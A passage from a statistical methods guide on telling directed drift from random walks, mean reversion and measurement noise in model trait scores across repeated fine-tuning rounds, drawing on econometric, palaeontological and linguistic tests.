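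The residuals can at least give a warning. The Durbin–Watson statistic divides the sum of squared changes between neighbouring residuals by the sum of squared residuals. It is near 2 for independent scatter and near 0 for a long walk. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988) showed that standard F tests discriminate poorly between a trend and a random walk, while the Durbin–Watson statistic is informative. However, the statistic needs a long series. In Granger and Newbold's regressions on 50 points, it averaged 0.32 for pure walks and 0.73 for walks with added noise. In the running example, it would average about 1.6 for an undirected walk and 2.2 for independent scatter, but it varies by more than half a point from one series to the next.

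### A test on the mean step

The basic model leads to a more suitable test. The change in score from one round to the next is

d(t) = y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + w(t) + e(t) − e(t−1)

so the average of the T changes estimates the mean step μ. When the evaluator adds the changes up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

estimated mean step = (y(T) − y(0)) / T

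with variance σ²/T + 2v/T². Only the first and last scores affect this estimate. Without measurement noise, the scores in between help to estimate the step variance but reveal nothing more about the direction. With noise they do add some information about it, which generalised least squares can use.

In the running example the variance is 4/10 + 4.5/100 = 0.445, so the standard error is 0.67 points per round. This is the net-change test expressed per round, so it detects a true mean step of 1 point only about a third of the time. If the evaluator predicted an increase before seeing any scores and tests only for an increase, the power rises to 44%.

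Better measurement hardly helps. Even if the scores were measured without error, the standard error would still be 0.63 and the power 35%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the ten random steps. Reaching 80% power with one lineage takes about 33 rounds. The alternative is to average over replicate lineages.

These figures assume the evaluator knows both variances. Scoring the same model twice gives v, and subtracting 2v from the variance of the changes estimates σ². With ten changes, that estimate is rough. Even without measurement noise, allowing for the uncertainty in σ² lowers the power from 35% to about 29%.

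#### Negatively correlated changes

It is tempting to apply an ordinary one-sample t-test to the ten changes, but measurement noise makes neighbouring changes dependent. If the round 4 score is 2 points too high by chance, the change into round 4 is 2 points too large and the change out of it is 2 points too small. The correlation between neighbouring changes is

−v / (σ² + 2v)

which is −2.25/8.5, or −0.26, in the example. It is zero when there is no measurement noise and −0.5 when there is nothing else.

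The t-test does not account for this cancellation and uses a standard error of about 0.95 instead of 0.67. It gives false alarms in under 2% of undirected lineages, but it detects a mean step of 1 in only about 10% of lineages. Other tests can have the opposite problem and give too many false alarms. When Granger and Newbold regressed the changes in one noisy walk on the changes in others, they found relationships about twice as often as they should have.

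An evaluator could in principle use the correlation to estimate how much of the scatter is measurement noise. With ten changes, however, its standard error is about 0.3, so the evaluator could not tell −0.26 from zero. Scoring the same model again is a much better way to estimate v.

#### Generalised least squares

Generalised least squares uses the known correlations to find the weights that minimise the variance. In the running example, the first and last changes get a weight of about 7.8% each and the middle ones about 10.8%. This amounts to averaging a few scores at each end of the lineage. The estimate of the final level is about 72% the last score, 20% the one before and 6% the one before that, and the estimate of the starting level weights the earliest scores in the same way. The evaluator divides the difference between the two averages by 9.2 rounds instead of 10, because they are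 slightly closer together than rounds 0 and 10.

The table gives the true standard deviation of three estimates of the mean step over ten rounds. The steps have a standard deviation of 2 in the first two columns of figures, and there are no random steps in the last.

| Estimate | Measurement SD 1.5 | Measurement SD 5 | No random steps, measurement SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last scores | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
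| Regression slope | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Generalised least squares | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

In the running example all three are about equally good. When scores are noisy, using only two of them is wasteful. The regression slope does well throughout, so the false trends come from its stated standard error and not from the slope itself. Canjels and Watson, crediting Durlauf and Phillips, report that for a long random walk without measurement noise the slope is 5/6 as efficient as the average change. An evaluator who has already fitted a line can therefore keep the slope and replace its standard error. With n scores and the basic model, the correct variance is

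1.2σ²(n² + 1) / (n(n² − 1)) + 12v / (n(n² − 1))

For an undirected walk this gives the 0.68 in the table.

Every version of the test also assumes that future steps will resemble those in the sample. Romano and Tirlea construct a series that rises at almost every step but has rare falls large enough to make its long-run trend downward. Suppose a trait gains 1 point in 95% of rounds and loses 30 points in the other 5%. Its mean step is −0.55, yet about 60% of ten-round lineages would rise in every round. No calculation on the scores from those lineages could reveal the falls, so an evaluator would need some other reason to expect them, such as an occasional bad batch of data.

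### Unit-root and KPSS tests

The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on whether there are random steps. Without them, a mean step of 1 is seven standard errors from zero and ten rounds are plenty, but with them it is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Economists have tests for whether random steps accumulate, and it seems natural to run one before choosing a standard error.

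A series with b = 1 in the mean-reversion equation has a *unit root*, which means that a random step never fades. The Dickey–Fuller test subtracts the previous value from both sides and fits

y(t) − y(t−1) = constant + δy(t−1) + error

where δ = b − 1. The null hypothesis is δ = 0, a unit root, and the alternative is δ < 0, which means that high scores tend to fall and low scores tend to rise. As Di Persio (2015), in *Autoregressive approaches to import–export time series I*, explains, the ratio of δ to its standard error does not follow a normal distribution under this null, so the test needs its own critical values. In long series the 5% threshold is about −2.86, compared with −1.64 for an ordinary one-sided test.

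The KPSS test (Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin) has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series is stationary around a level or a line. It subtracts that level or line and keeps a running total of the residuals from the first round onward. This total tends to stay closer to zero for a stationary series than for a random walk. The test statistic is the sum of the squared running totals, divided by n² times an estimate of the residual variance that allows for autocorrelation, where n is the number of rounds. A large value is evidence against stationarity.

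With a long series, the two tests can support each other. If Dickey–Fuller rejects its null hypothesis and KPSS doesn't, the trait probably reverts to a level. With ten or twenty rounds, often neither test rejects, and an evaluator who runs only one is likely to accept that test's null hypothesis.

Slow mean reversion looks like a random walk, which is part of the difficulty. With b = 0.95, a trait needs more than 13 rounds to close half its distance from the fixed level. If the trait starts at that level and its steps have a standard deviation of 2 points, its standard deviation after ten rounds is 5.1 points, compared with 6.3 for a random walk. One lineage provides a single draw from one of these distributions.

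Economists have had trouble testing for unit roots even in much longer series. Stock and Watson describe a study in which Nelson and Plosser ran Dickey–Fuller tests on fourteen annual US series, each with 60 to 100 years of data, and rejected a unit root only for unemployment. Stock (1991), in *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in macroeconomic time series*, found wide confidence intervals for b in many of the same series, so failing to reject was weak evidence for a unit root. Stock and Watson add that no finite series can show with certainty whether there is a unit root.

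Measurement noise in trait scores can also look like mean reversion, because a score that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one. In the running example, noise alone adds an apparent pull of roughly a quarter of the distance per round, even though the true trait is a random walk. Smeekes and Wilms (2020) warn in *bootUR*, a paper on software for these tests, that unit-root tests easily get the wrong false-alarm rate in small samples when they neglect this kind of correlation between successive changes. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test allows for it by including earlier changes in the regression. But with ten rounds and one earlier change, the regression has only nine equations for estimating four coefficients: the constant and those on the trend, the previous score and the earlier change.

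For the KPSS test, the evaluator also has to choose how many rounds of autocorrelation to allow for. With none, the test rejects slowly mean-reverting series as well as random walks, and with several, it has little power on eleven scores.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to include a trend in the test before knowing whether there is one. Smeekes and Wijler (2019), in *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration*, note that including a trend makes unit-root tests considerably less powerful, while leaving out a real one makes their false-alarm rate wrong.

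Even a decisive unit-root test can't show whether the scores have a directed drift. A random walk has b = 1 whether its mean step is 1 or zero, so the Dickey–Fuller null hypothesis is true in both cases. Rejecting a unit root doesn't rule out directed drift either, because if the regression includes a trend, the scores may be scattering around a steeply rising line. A unit-root test can help in choosing the standard error for the mean step, but the mean step still needs its own test.

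Canjels and Watson suggest a cautious approach, which is to find the range of b consistent with the data and then compute the interval for the slope using the largest value in that range, which gives the widest interval. They applied this to growth in output per person in 128 countries with at least 20 annual observations each, and most of the intervals were wide. For a ten-round lineage, the range of b will nearly always include 1, so the evaluator can usually skip the unit-root test and use the random-walk standard error, unless the design of the loop prevents anything from carrying over between rounds.

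### Trends in the measuring instrument

A trend can be highly statistically significant and still have nothing to do with training. *The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) measured how far language models' next-word probabilities are from uniform, on a scale from 0, where every word is equally likely, to 1, where a single word has all the probability. The study covered 31,200 texts generated by seven models, none of which were trained during the study. As one check, it regressed the measure on the order in which the texts were generated, adjusting for sampling temperature, and found a slope of about 0.000015 per text with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴.

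Since the models were fixed, the trend must have come from the way Hryszko ran the measurements. He attributes it to the state of the hardware or to changes in numerical precision during long runs, and recommends shuffling the order of prompts and temperatures. Prompt order may also explain part of the trend, because the regression did not adjust for prompt type.

The tiny p-value reflects the thousands of data points as much as the strength of the effect. The change from one text to the next is trivial, but it might matter more over a whole run, depending on how Hryszko numbered the texts. Each model in the main study generated 5,400 texts, over which the slope would add up to 0.08. By comparison, the three main transformer models, which come from different developers, differed by only 0.008 on ordinary prompts.

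In a lineage, this kind of instrument trend adds directly to the mean step. If the evaluator scores each model as soon as it finishes training, the scoring order matches the round order, and none of these tests can separate a trend in the instrument from a trend in the models. Saving every round's model and scoring them all in random order makes the scoring order independent of the round number.

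## Comparing whole-path models by likelihood

A trend test compares a series with a single null hypothesis, but palaeontologists usually have several explanations in mind for a fossil sequence. Their data look much like trait scores, with ten or twenty averages along one lineage, each with a measurement error of known size. Their standard method fits a model for each explanation and compares how probable the observed path is under each one. This probability (strictly a probability density, for continuous scores) is the model's *likelihood*.

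### Hunt's likelihood and the rival models

The palaeontologist Gene Hunt first published the method in 2006, in *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution*. It works with the changes between neighbouring samples. Suppose T rounds separate two scores whose measurement variances are v₁ and v₂. Under the basic model, the change in score Δy is normal with mean Tμ and variance V = Tσ² + v₁ + v₂, so its log-likelihood is

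log L = −½ ln(2πV) − (Δy − Tμ)² / (2V)

Adding this up over all the changes gives the log-likelihood of the series, and a numerical search finds the μ and σ² that maximize it. T can differ from one change to the next, so the method works even when some rounds have no score.

For fossils, v is the variance among specimens divided by their number. The equivalent for a trait score is the variance among answers divided by the number of answers, but this is too small when answers to related questions are correlated. In *Package ‘paleoTS’*, the manual for his software, Hunt (2024) explains that any statistic that isn't a simple mean can be handled by entering its squared standard error as the variance and setting the sample size to one. An evaluator can do the same with a resampled standard error like Kaplan's.

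Setting μ to zero gives the undirected walk. In *stasis*, the true values scatter independently around a fixed level. In *strict stasis*, they do not move, so all observed variation is measurement noise. The *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck* model is mean reversion in continuous time. Its parameter α sets the strength of the pull toward the fixed level. The expected distance from that level is multiplied by e^(−α) each round, so b = 0.7 corresponds to α = 0.36.

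Hunt later added a second way to calculate the likelihood, which *Supplemental Material for Hunt and Carrano (2010)* describes alongside the first. This *joint* version treats the whole series as one draw from a multivariate normal distribution. Under a directed walk, the score in round t has mean x(0) + μt and variance tσ² + v. The scores in rounds s and t, where s is the earlier round, have covariance sσ² because they share the first s random steps. The starting value x(0) becomes an extra parameter to estimate.

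### What an extra parameter costs

A directed walk always fits at least as well as an undirected one, because it can set its mean step to zero. A fair comparison therefore needs a penalty for extra parameters. Hunt's software uses the corrected Akaike information criterion,

AICc = −2 log L + 2K + 2K(K+1)/(n − K − 1)

where K is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of scores. The model with the lowest AICc has the most support. To turn the values into *Akaike weights*, the evaluator takes each model's distance Δ from the lowest AICc, calculates e^(−Δ/2), and divides by the sum over all models. A weight is often read as the probability that a model is the best approximation among those compared, so it depends on which models the evaluator included.

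In the joint version, an undirected walk has two parameters and a directed walk has three. The directed walk is preferred only if it lowers −2 log L by more than 3.9 with eleven scores, 20 with five scores, or 2 in a very long series.

This arithmetic explains a result that surprised Hohmann and colleagues. They simulated directed walks, undirected walks and stasis, sampled each at between 5 and 200 points, and fitted all three models. With five points, every directed series was classified as an undirected walk, as expected given the 20-unit AICc penalty for the extra parameter. For undirected series, average support for the correct model fell as the series got longer, to about 60% at 200 points. In a long series, the undirected walk is only about 2 AICc units ahead even when the fitted mean step is exactly zero, so its weight against a directed walk cannot exceed about 73%. Chance alone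 gives the directed walk the lower AICc in about 16% of long undirected series.

Stasis was also hard to identify in short series, and with 15 points or fewer it could be mistaken for an undirected walk. Directed walks were identified with weights above 90% in every series longer than five points, but their drift was very strong. The mean change over the series was 10 units and the random part had a standard deviation of 1.4, a ratio of seven. In the running example the ratio is about 1.5.

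A model's name can also mislead. In *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*, stasis had a weight of 57% and the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model 31%. The fitted Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model had a pull of only 0.001 towards a size about 17 times the average in the data. Such a weak pull towards such a distant size produces practically a straight rise, so a reader should check the fitted values before calling a series mean-reverting.

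### A ten-round series, fitted

Suppose an evaluator in the running example records the scores 50, 53, 51, 56, 55, 53, 54, 58, 61, 59 and 60. The net change is 10 points, which is the expected change for a mean step of 1. The evaluator knows that the measurement variance is 2.25 and estimates the other parameters with the joint version.

| Model | Parameters | Fitted step variance | −2 log L | AICc | Weight |
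|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict stasis | 1 | none | 89.0 | 91.5 | under 0.1% |
| Stasis | 2 | none | 58.8 | 64.3 | 0.2% |
| Undirected walk | 2 | 3.5 | 50.4 | 55.9 | 13% |
| Directed walk | 3 | 0 | 42.8 | 52.2 | 81% |
| Mean reversion | 4 | 0 | 42.8 | 57.4 | 6% |

Even undirected lineages move at least 10 points about 13% of the time, although the directed walk, with a mean step of 0.97, seems to fit much better.

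The conflict arises because the directed walk's fitted step variance is zero, which reduces the model to a straight line plus measurement noise. The scores scatter around the best line with a variance of 3.4, not much more than the 2.25 expected from measurement noise alone, so the model can fit them without random steps. The result is the same false trend that ordinary regression produces. The mean-reversion model fits equally well by approximating that line, but it is penalized for a fourth parameter.

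If the step variance of both walks is fixed at the running example's true value of 4, the directed walk's advantage in −2 log L falls from 7.7 to 2.2. The undirected walk then has the lower AICc, with a weight of 61% against 39% for the directed walk.

Hunt's original version, based on changes, also gives a different result. It estimates a step variance of 2.9 for the undirected walk and 1.9 for the directed one. The directed walk's advantage is only 1.5, and with ten changes it would need 3.2 to be preferred, so the undirected walk gets 71% of the weight. This version has the opposite fault of overstating the uncertainty in the mean step, as the one-sample t-test on the changes does.

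The same set of scores gives directed drift a weight of about 29%, 39% or 86% against the undirected walk, depending on how the evaluator handles the step variance. An evaluator who reports an Akaike weight for a series this short should also report the fitted step variance.

### Ergon's simulations

Ergon studied the same weakness in May 2026, using the version based on changes. He simulated directed walks of 1,000 time steps, with a mean step of 0.1 and a step variance of 0.1, and kept ten samples from each. The trait rose by about 100 units, ten times the standard deviation of its random part, so the direction was clear.

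In the first set of 1,000 runs, each sample had 30 individuals and a standard error of 0.18, similar to the errors in Hunt's simulations. Ergon considered these unrealistically small. In the second set, he raised the variance among individuals from 1 to 400, which gave standard errors of 3.7, comparable to those in real fossil data. In the third, he also made the sampling times irregular and varied the number of individuals per sample between 3 and 60. The table gives means and standard deviations over the runs.

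| | Small errors | Large errors | Large errors, irregular samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step variance, true value 0.1 | 0.087 ± 0.043 | 0.084 ± 0.188 | 0.078 ± 0.227 |
| Runs with a negative step variance | not reported | 397 | 439 |
| Mean step, from changes | 0.100 ± 0.011 | 0.100 ± 0.012 | 0.100 ± 0.017 |
| Slope, generalised least squares | 0.100 ± 0.011 | 0.100 ± 0.012 | 0.100 ± 0.012 |
| Weighted squared error, from changes | 4.8 | 8.5 | 17.1 |
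| Weighted squared error, generalised least squares | 4.8 | 6.9 | 6.8 |

The method in effect subtracts the measurement variance from the observed scatter, so its estimate of the step variance can be negative when the scatter is small. Because a true variance cannot be negative, the analyst then has to set the step variance to zero, which turns the walk into a straight line with sampling error. Ergon's noisy runs had 2.7 times as much measurement variance as random-step variance in each change. In the running example the ratio is 1.1, and about one lineage in five would still give a negative estimate.

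The mean step was right on average in all three sets. But in individual runs with irregular samples, it was up to 50% above or below the slope from generalised least squares. Generalised least squares makes better use of the scores between the first and last, which helps when some scores are much noisier than others.

Ergon then reanalysed four fossil series: one of bryozoans, two of ostracods (small crustaceans) and one of sticklebacks. The estimated step variance was negative in all four. When the step variance is zero, generalised least squares becomes weighted least squares. Compared with weighted least squares, the version based on changes gave slopes 21% and 41% lower for the ostracods. The slopes differed by 5% for the bryozoans and by under 1% for the sticklebacks.

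Ergon concludes that generalised least squares is the better method when measurement errors are large. His conclusion is convincing for estimating a slope. But the method also needs a step variance, and he seems to have supplied the true one in his simulations, since he leaves estimating the covariances from data to future work. He also judged the methods by how closely they followed the true path, and nearly all his simulations had a strong direction, so his results don't include false-alarm rates. An evaluator who sets the step variance to zero because its estimate was negative may get a good slope estimate, but the slope's standard error will be too small if random steps did occur.

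### The joint version

Ergon's criticism of the slopes does not apply to the joint version, which has the same means and covariances as his generalised least squares. For any given step variance the two methods produce the same slope, and they differ only in where the step variance comes from. Hunt, in *Basics of paleoTS*, makes the joint version the default and shows why with a simulated trend of 40 noisy samples. The joint fit clearly favours the directed walk over the undirected walk, while the fit based on changes favours it only slightly.

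The criticism of the step variance does apply, and it may be more serious here. Maximum likelihood does not correct for the movement that a fitted line absorbs, so it tends to underestimate the step variance in a short series. The directed walk's estimate can then fall to zero, as in the worked series, while the undirected walk still needs a large step variance to account for the same net change. Most of the directed walk's advantage comes from that difference.

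Simulation provides a better threshold than AICc. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, had a similar problem with gene frequencies, where the unknown population size determines how large the random steps are. They simulated a million series without selection for each setting and compared the likelihoods of models with and without it. The usual chi-squared threshold gave too many false positives, even with 100 time points in some settings. The excess was less than twofold at significance levels above 1%, but at very strict levels the test sometimes rejected the null hypothesis 50 times as often as it should have.

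Their remedy, the *empirical likelihood ratio test*, is easy to apply to trait scores. The evaluator first fits the undirected walk, which gives a step variance of 3.5 in the worked series. She then simulates several thousand undirected lineages with that step variance and the known measurement variance, fits both walks to each one, and records the directed walk's advantage. The p-value is the share of simulated lineages with an advantage of at least 7.7. The simulated fits can also collapse to a step variance of zero, so the test accounts for that possibility. The result still depends on the estimate of 3.5, so the simulation is worth repeating with a few other values.

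### Estimating an attractor from start and end values

Slow mean reversion and a random walk are nearly impossible to tell apart in one short lineage. Telling them apart is much easier with lineages that start from very different trait values, because mean reversion moves high values down and low values up toward the same fixed level.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to text in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. A model received a human-written text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The next copy of the model received the result and the same instruction, and so on for 50 generations. They ran six models from 20 starting texts, five times each, and measured every text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. No model was retrained, so the results do not show how a trait behaves under repeated fine-tuning, but the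 same method of analysis can be applied there.

For each combination of model, instruction and property, they fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value

If another 50 generations would follow the same rule, the value stops changing at the *attractor*, I/(1 − s), where the final and initial values are equal. The attractor's strength is 1 − s, which is 1 if the starting value has no effect on the final value and 0 if the full difference between starting values remains at the end.

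In the basic mean-reversion model, s over n rounds equals bⁿ. With a fixed level of 50 and b = 0.9, ten rounds give s = 0.35 and I = 32.6, so a lineage that starts at 20 should end near 40, and one that starts at 80 should end near 60. The attractor is at I/(1 − s) = 32.6/0.65, or 50. A random walk has s = 1 and no attractor. Directed drift also has s = 1, but all the lineages move by the same amount on average, so I equals n times the mean step.

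The gain over a single lineage is large. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 ten-round lineages with the step and measurement variances of the running example, and the starting values have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of s is then about 0.07. A pull with b = 0.95 gives s = 0.60, which is more than five standard errors below the random-walk value. The evaluator could get this spread of starting values by varying how strongly the seed data express the trait.

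Perez and colleagues found s between −1 and 1 in every combination, so each had an attractor by their definition. Attraction was strongest for the instruction to continue the text and weakest for the instruction to rephrase it. It was also stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties. As a check, they estimated the attractors from the first ten generations and judged by eye that the predictions matched the texts at generation 50.

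Two of their choices need care when an evaluator applies the method to fine-tuning. The first generation turns human writing into model writing, and this one-off change also lowers s. The evaluator can avoid this by starting from the output of round 1. The straight line also allows only one attractor. In the two Llama models, the distribution of final positivity had two peaks, and a line fitted to such data can put the attractor at a value where few chains end.

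### The frequency increment test for rates

When a trait score is a share of answers, its random steps shrink near 0 and 1, as in Wright–Fisher sampling. The second test that Feder and colleagues developed, the *frequency increment test*, rescales each change to allow for this. If p(i) is the share at time t(i), the rescaled change is

Y(i) = (p(i) − p(i−1)) / √(2p(i−1)(1 − p(i−1))(t(i) − t(i−1)))

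Without selection, these values are roughly normal with mean zero and equal variance, as long as the share stays away from 0 and 1. A one-sample t-test then checks whether their mean is zero:

t = Ȳ / (S/√L)

where Ȳ is the mean of the L rescaled changes and S their standard deviation. The statistic has L − 1 degrees of freedom, and the evaluator does not need to know the population size.

A rise from 5% to 8% gives Y = 0.097, while a rise from 50% to 53% gives 0.042, so the test gives a 3-point rise more than twice as much weight near the edge of the range as in the middle. Suppose the share of flattering answers over six scorings is 20%, 24%, 23%, 28%, 31% and 30%. The five rescaled changes are 0.071, −0.017, 0.084, 0.047 and −0.015. Their mean is 0.034 with a standard error of 0.021, so t = 1.6 and the p-value is about 18%. The share grew by half, but the rise is not significant because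 five changes give only a rough estimate of the size of the random steps.

The formula ignores measurement noise. In simulations by Feder and colleagues, the p-values stayed accurate when each frequency came from 500 sampled individuals. With 100 or fewer, the test became too conservative and lost power. Power also falls when selection is very strong, because the frequency reaches 0 or 1 early and later samples add no information. The test would therefore work poorly on a trait that goes from 10% to 99% of answers in two rounds, even though the change would be obvious.

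#### English verbs and the effect of binning

In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (2017), Newberry, Ahern and colleagues applied the test to 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They rejected pure chance at the 5% level for six verbs. The irregular form was gaining in four of these ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove"). With 36 tests, chance alone would produce about two such results, and they estimated the share of false discoveries among the six at 30%.

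Newberry and colleagues also studied the spread of "do", as in the change from "say not that" to "don't say that". The test rejected chance for negative statements and commands but not for questions. They suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then preferred it elsewhere for consistency. But the p-values for questions were 18% and 27%, which are weak evidence that chance was the only cause. When discussing the verbs, they warn that failing to reject chance does not rule out selection.

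To get usable frequencies, they had to group the years into 6 to 13 bins per verb. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with 13 ways of binning. With most of them, about five verbs were still significant, but not always the same ones. "Sneak" was significant with almost every set of variable-width bins and with none of the fixed-width ones. "Awake" was significant in only one of the 13.

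Binning can also create false positives. When Karjus and colleagues simulated series of 200 generations without selection, the test's false-positive rate was about 5% on the full series and rose when they merged neighbouring generations. Averaging neighbouring points on a random walk makes successive changes between the averages positively correlated, by up to about 0.25, while the t-test assumes no correlation. In a long series with wide bins, that correlation alone would raise a 5% false-positive rate to about 11%.

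Fine-tuning is already divided into rounds, which serve as natural generations, so an evaluator has less reason to bin the data. She still chooses how often to score the model, whether to average neighbouring checkpoints and which rounds to include. Karjus and colleagues use an artificial series to show that the choice of rounds also matters. The whole series had a p-value of 2%, but neither end was significant by itself. If the evaluator fixes these choices before looking at the scores, she won't be tempted to pick the version that gives the answer she prefers.

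Rates close to zero need the most caution, and many safety evaluations produce them. In the verb data, "tell" had a p-value of 12%, low enough for Newberry and colleagues to list it among their weaker candidates. After the first three of its 12 bins, "telled" appeared only four times, never more than once in a bin. The test cannot handle a frequency of zero, so the analysis added one occurrence to each empty bin. In the last nine bins, the frequency of "telled" was therefore one divided by a changing total, and the test was detecting changes in how often people wrote "told". Similarly, if an evaluator found no harmful answers in most rounds, added one to each zero, and scored a different number of answers each time, the test would detect changes in the number of answers scored.

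## How variance and distance grow with the number of rounds

Testing a single lineage is difficult in large part because ten changes give only a rough estimate of the step variance. An evaluator who runs several lineages from the same starting model can also look at how quickly they spread apart. Measurement noise, random steps and lasting differences in direction all add to that spread, but their contributions grow at different rates.

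### The growth laws

Suppose each replicate lineage has its own mean step μᵢ, and these mean steps average μ with variance τ². After t rounds, the score of lineage i is

yᵢ(t) = x(0) + μᵢt + wᵢ(1) + … + wᵢ(t) + eᵢ(t)

The parts are independent, so their variances add. Multiplying μᵢ by t multiplies its variance by t². Each of the t random steps contributes σ², and the measurement contributes v once. The variance between lineages at round t is therefore

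V(t) = v + σ²t + τ²t²

The shared mean step μ does not appear in this formula because it moves every lineage by the same amount, μt, which shifts their average but not the distances between them. An evaluator who looks only at the spread would miss a trait that rose by a point per round in every lineage.

The squared change in score since round 0, or *squared displacement*, does depend on μ. Its average over lineages is

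D(t) = 2v + σ²t + (μ² + τ²)t²

The table applies both formulas to the running example. The squared displacements assume that all lineages have the same mean step, and the mean-reverting lineages start at their fixed level.

| Round | Variance, same mean step | Variance, mean steps differ (τ = 1) | Variance, mean reversion (b = 0.7) | Squared displacement, μ = 0 | Squared displacement, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
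| 1 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 14.3 | 8.2 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 47.3 | 9.9 | 24.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 42.3 | 142.3 | 10.1 | 44.5 | 144.5 |

Directed drift contributes more to expected squared displacement than random steps do once the number of rounds, t, exceeds σ²/μ², which is four here. If the mean step μ were 0.5, the threshold would be 16 rounds.

Under mean reversion, the variance levels off at v + σ²/(1 − b²) because the pull toward the mean keeps shrinking the effect of old steps. This happens within about five rounds when b = 0.7, but takes so long when b = 0.95 that an evaluator would need more than 80 lineages for an 80% chance of distinguishing the variance at round 10 from a random walk's.

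Variances are hard to estimate from a few lineages. With five, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, so the spread at a single round is rarely enough to tell whether the mean steps differ. A mixed-effects model can do better because it uses all the rounds to estimate σ² and τ² together.

### Slopes on log–log axes

If squared displacement grows in proportion to t^c, a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of t is a straight line with slope c. Random steps alone give a slope of 1, a persistent direction without random steps gives 2, and a trait that has stopped spreading gives 0. Physicists classify particle motion by this slope, but it is less reliable for trait scores.

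Measurement noise adds the same 2v to every point, which raises the early values by a larger proportion and flattens the line. In the running example, a line fitted to the expected values for rounds 1 to 10 has a slope of 0.73 for an undirected walk and 1.21 for a mean step of 1. A raw slope a little above 1 therefore looks like a random walk but may come from directed drift. Subtracting 2v before fitting raises the slopes to 1 and 1.46. The second is still well below 2 because random steps dominate the first few rounds.

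Estimates from a single path vary widely around these values. Kepten, Weron and colleagues (2015), in *Guidelines for the Fitting of Anomalous Diffusion Mean Square Displacement Graphs*, simulated particle paths of 10 to 2,000 points with known slopes. They averaged squared displacement over all overlapping windows of a given length and fitted a slope to the averages. When measurement errors were as large as a typical step, only about a fifth of the fits to short paths came within 0.1 of the true slope, and the average estimate was at least 0.3 too low. They advise against fitting paths of 300 points or fewer when errors are that large. When errors were half the size of a step, the best fits to short paths generally used windows of up to 10–20% of the path's length, which would be one or two rounds in a ten-round lineage. Errors in the running example are three quarters the size of a step,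 which puts it between these two cases.

#### Change per round

Noise also distorts comparisons of how fast a model changes. For an unchanged model in the running example, two scores differ by an average of 1.7 points in absolute value, however many rounds separate them. Dividing by the number of rounds gives 1.7 points per round over one round and 0.17 over ten, so the model seems to change ten times faster over the shorter interval.

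Biologists have long seen the same pattern in evolutionary rates, which seem fastest over short periods. In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) examined five datasets on subjects such as DNA, body size and extinction, and traced most of the pattern to measurement error. When they shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals, which destroys any real relationship between the two, the pattern hardly changed. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 rates of body-size change, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in the real rates. The same model fitted to shuffled data still explained an average of 85.6% of that variation.

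Random steps have a weaker effect of the same kind, because typical displacement grows only as √t. In the running example, an undirected lineage moves an average of 2.3 points per round when measured over one round and 0.53 when measured over ten. A developer seeing these figures might wrongly conclude that training had begun to settle.

#### Correlated steps

A random walk can seem to have a lasting direction when each step points roughly the same way as the last. *Random walk models in biology* (Codling et al., 2008) describes this pattern in animals that tend to keep their heading. The influence of the first heading fades until all directions are equally likely. *When to be discrete*, a study of animal movement models, distinguishes this short-term persistence from a constant pull towards a place.

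Suppose neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.8, steps two rounds apart 0.64, and so on. Without measurement noise, the log–log slope is 1.8 between rounds 1 and 5, almost what a persistent direction would give, but only 1.07 between rounds 50 and 100. A ten-round lineage would end long before the slope fell that far.

Dividing squared displacement by elapsed time makes the transition easier to see, because the ratio keeps rising under directed movement and stays constant for a random walk. *An Excitable Cortex and Memory Model Successfully Predicts New Pseudopod Dynamics* plots this ratio for simulated crawling cells, which keep their heading for about four minutes. The curve rises at first and then levels off.

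In repeated fine-tuning, steps could be correlated if neighbouring rounds share training examples, or if continued training carries over the optimizer's momentum, its running average of recent updates. Replicate lineages help distinguish correlated steps from directed drift. If each lineage has its own random steps, the lineages move in different directions and their average stays near the starting value, whereas a shared mean step moves the average.

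#### Bounded scores

Differences between lineages shrink on a percentage scale as rates approach 0% or 100%. Suppose the log-odds of flattering the user have a standard deviation of 0.5 across lineages. When the middle lineage flatters in 50% of answers, those one standard deviation below and above it are at 38% and 62%. When the middle lineage reaches 95%, they are at 92% and 97%. The spread has shrunk from 24 points to 5, although the lineages differ as much as before in log-odds. An evaluator working with percentages could therefore mistake a strong shared drift towards 100% for mean reversion. Plotting the average alongside the variance would reveal the drift.

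#### Weights and behaviour

The slope also depends on what the evaluator measures. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints from the original training of Pythia, a family of open language models. For five model sizes, they measured squared distance from the checkpoint at step 120,000 over the next 10,000 steps. The log–log slope was between 0.83 and 1.1 for the weights, close to the 1 expected of a random walk, but only 0.15 to 0.33 for the log-probabilities that the checkpoints assigned to 10,000 fixed texts. With a slope of 0.2, ten times as many steps multiply the squared distance by about 1.6, compared with 10 for a random walk.

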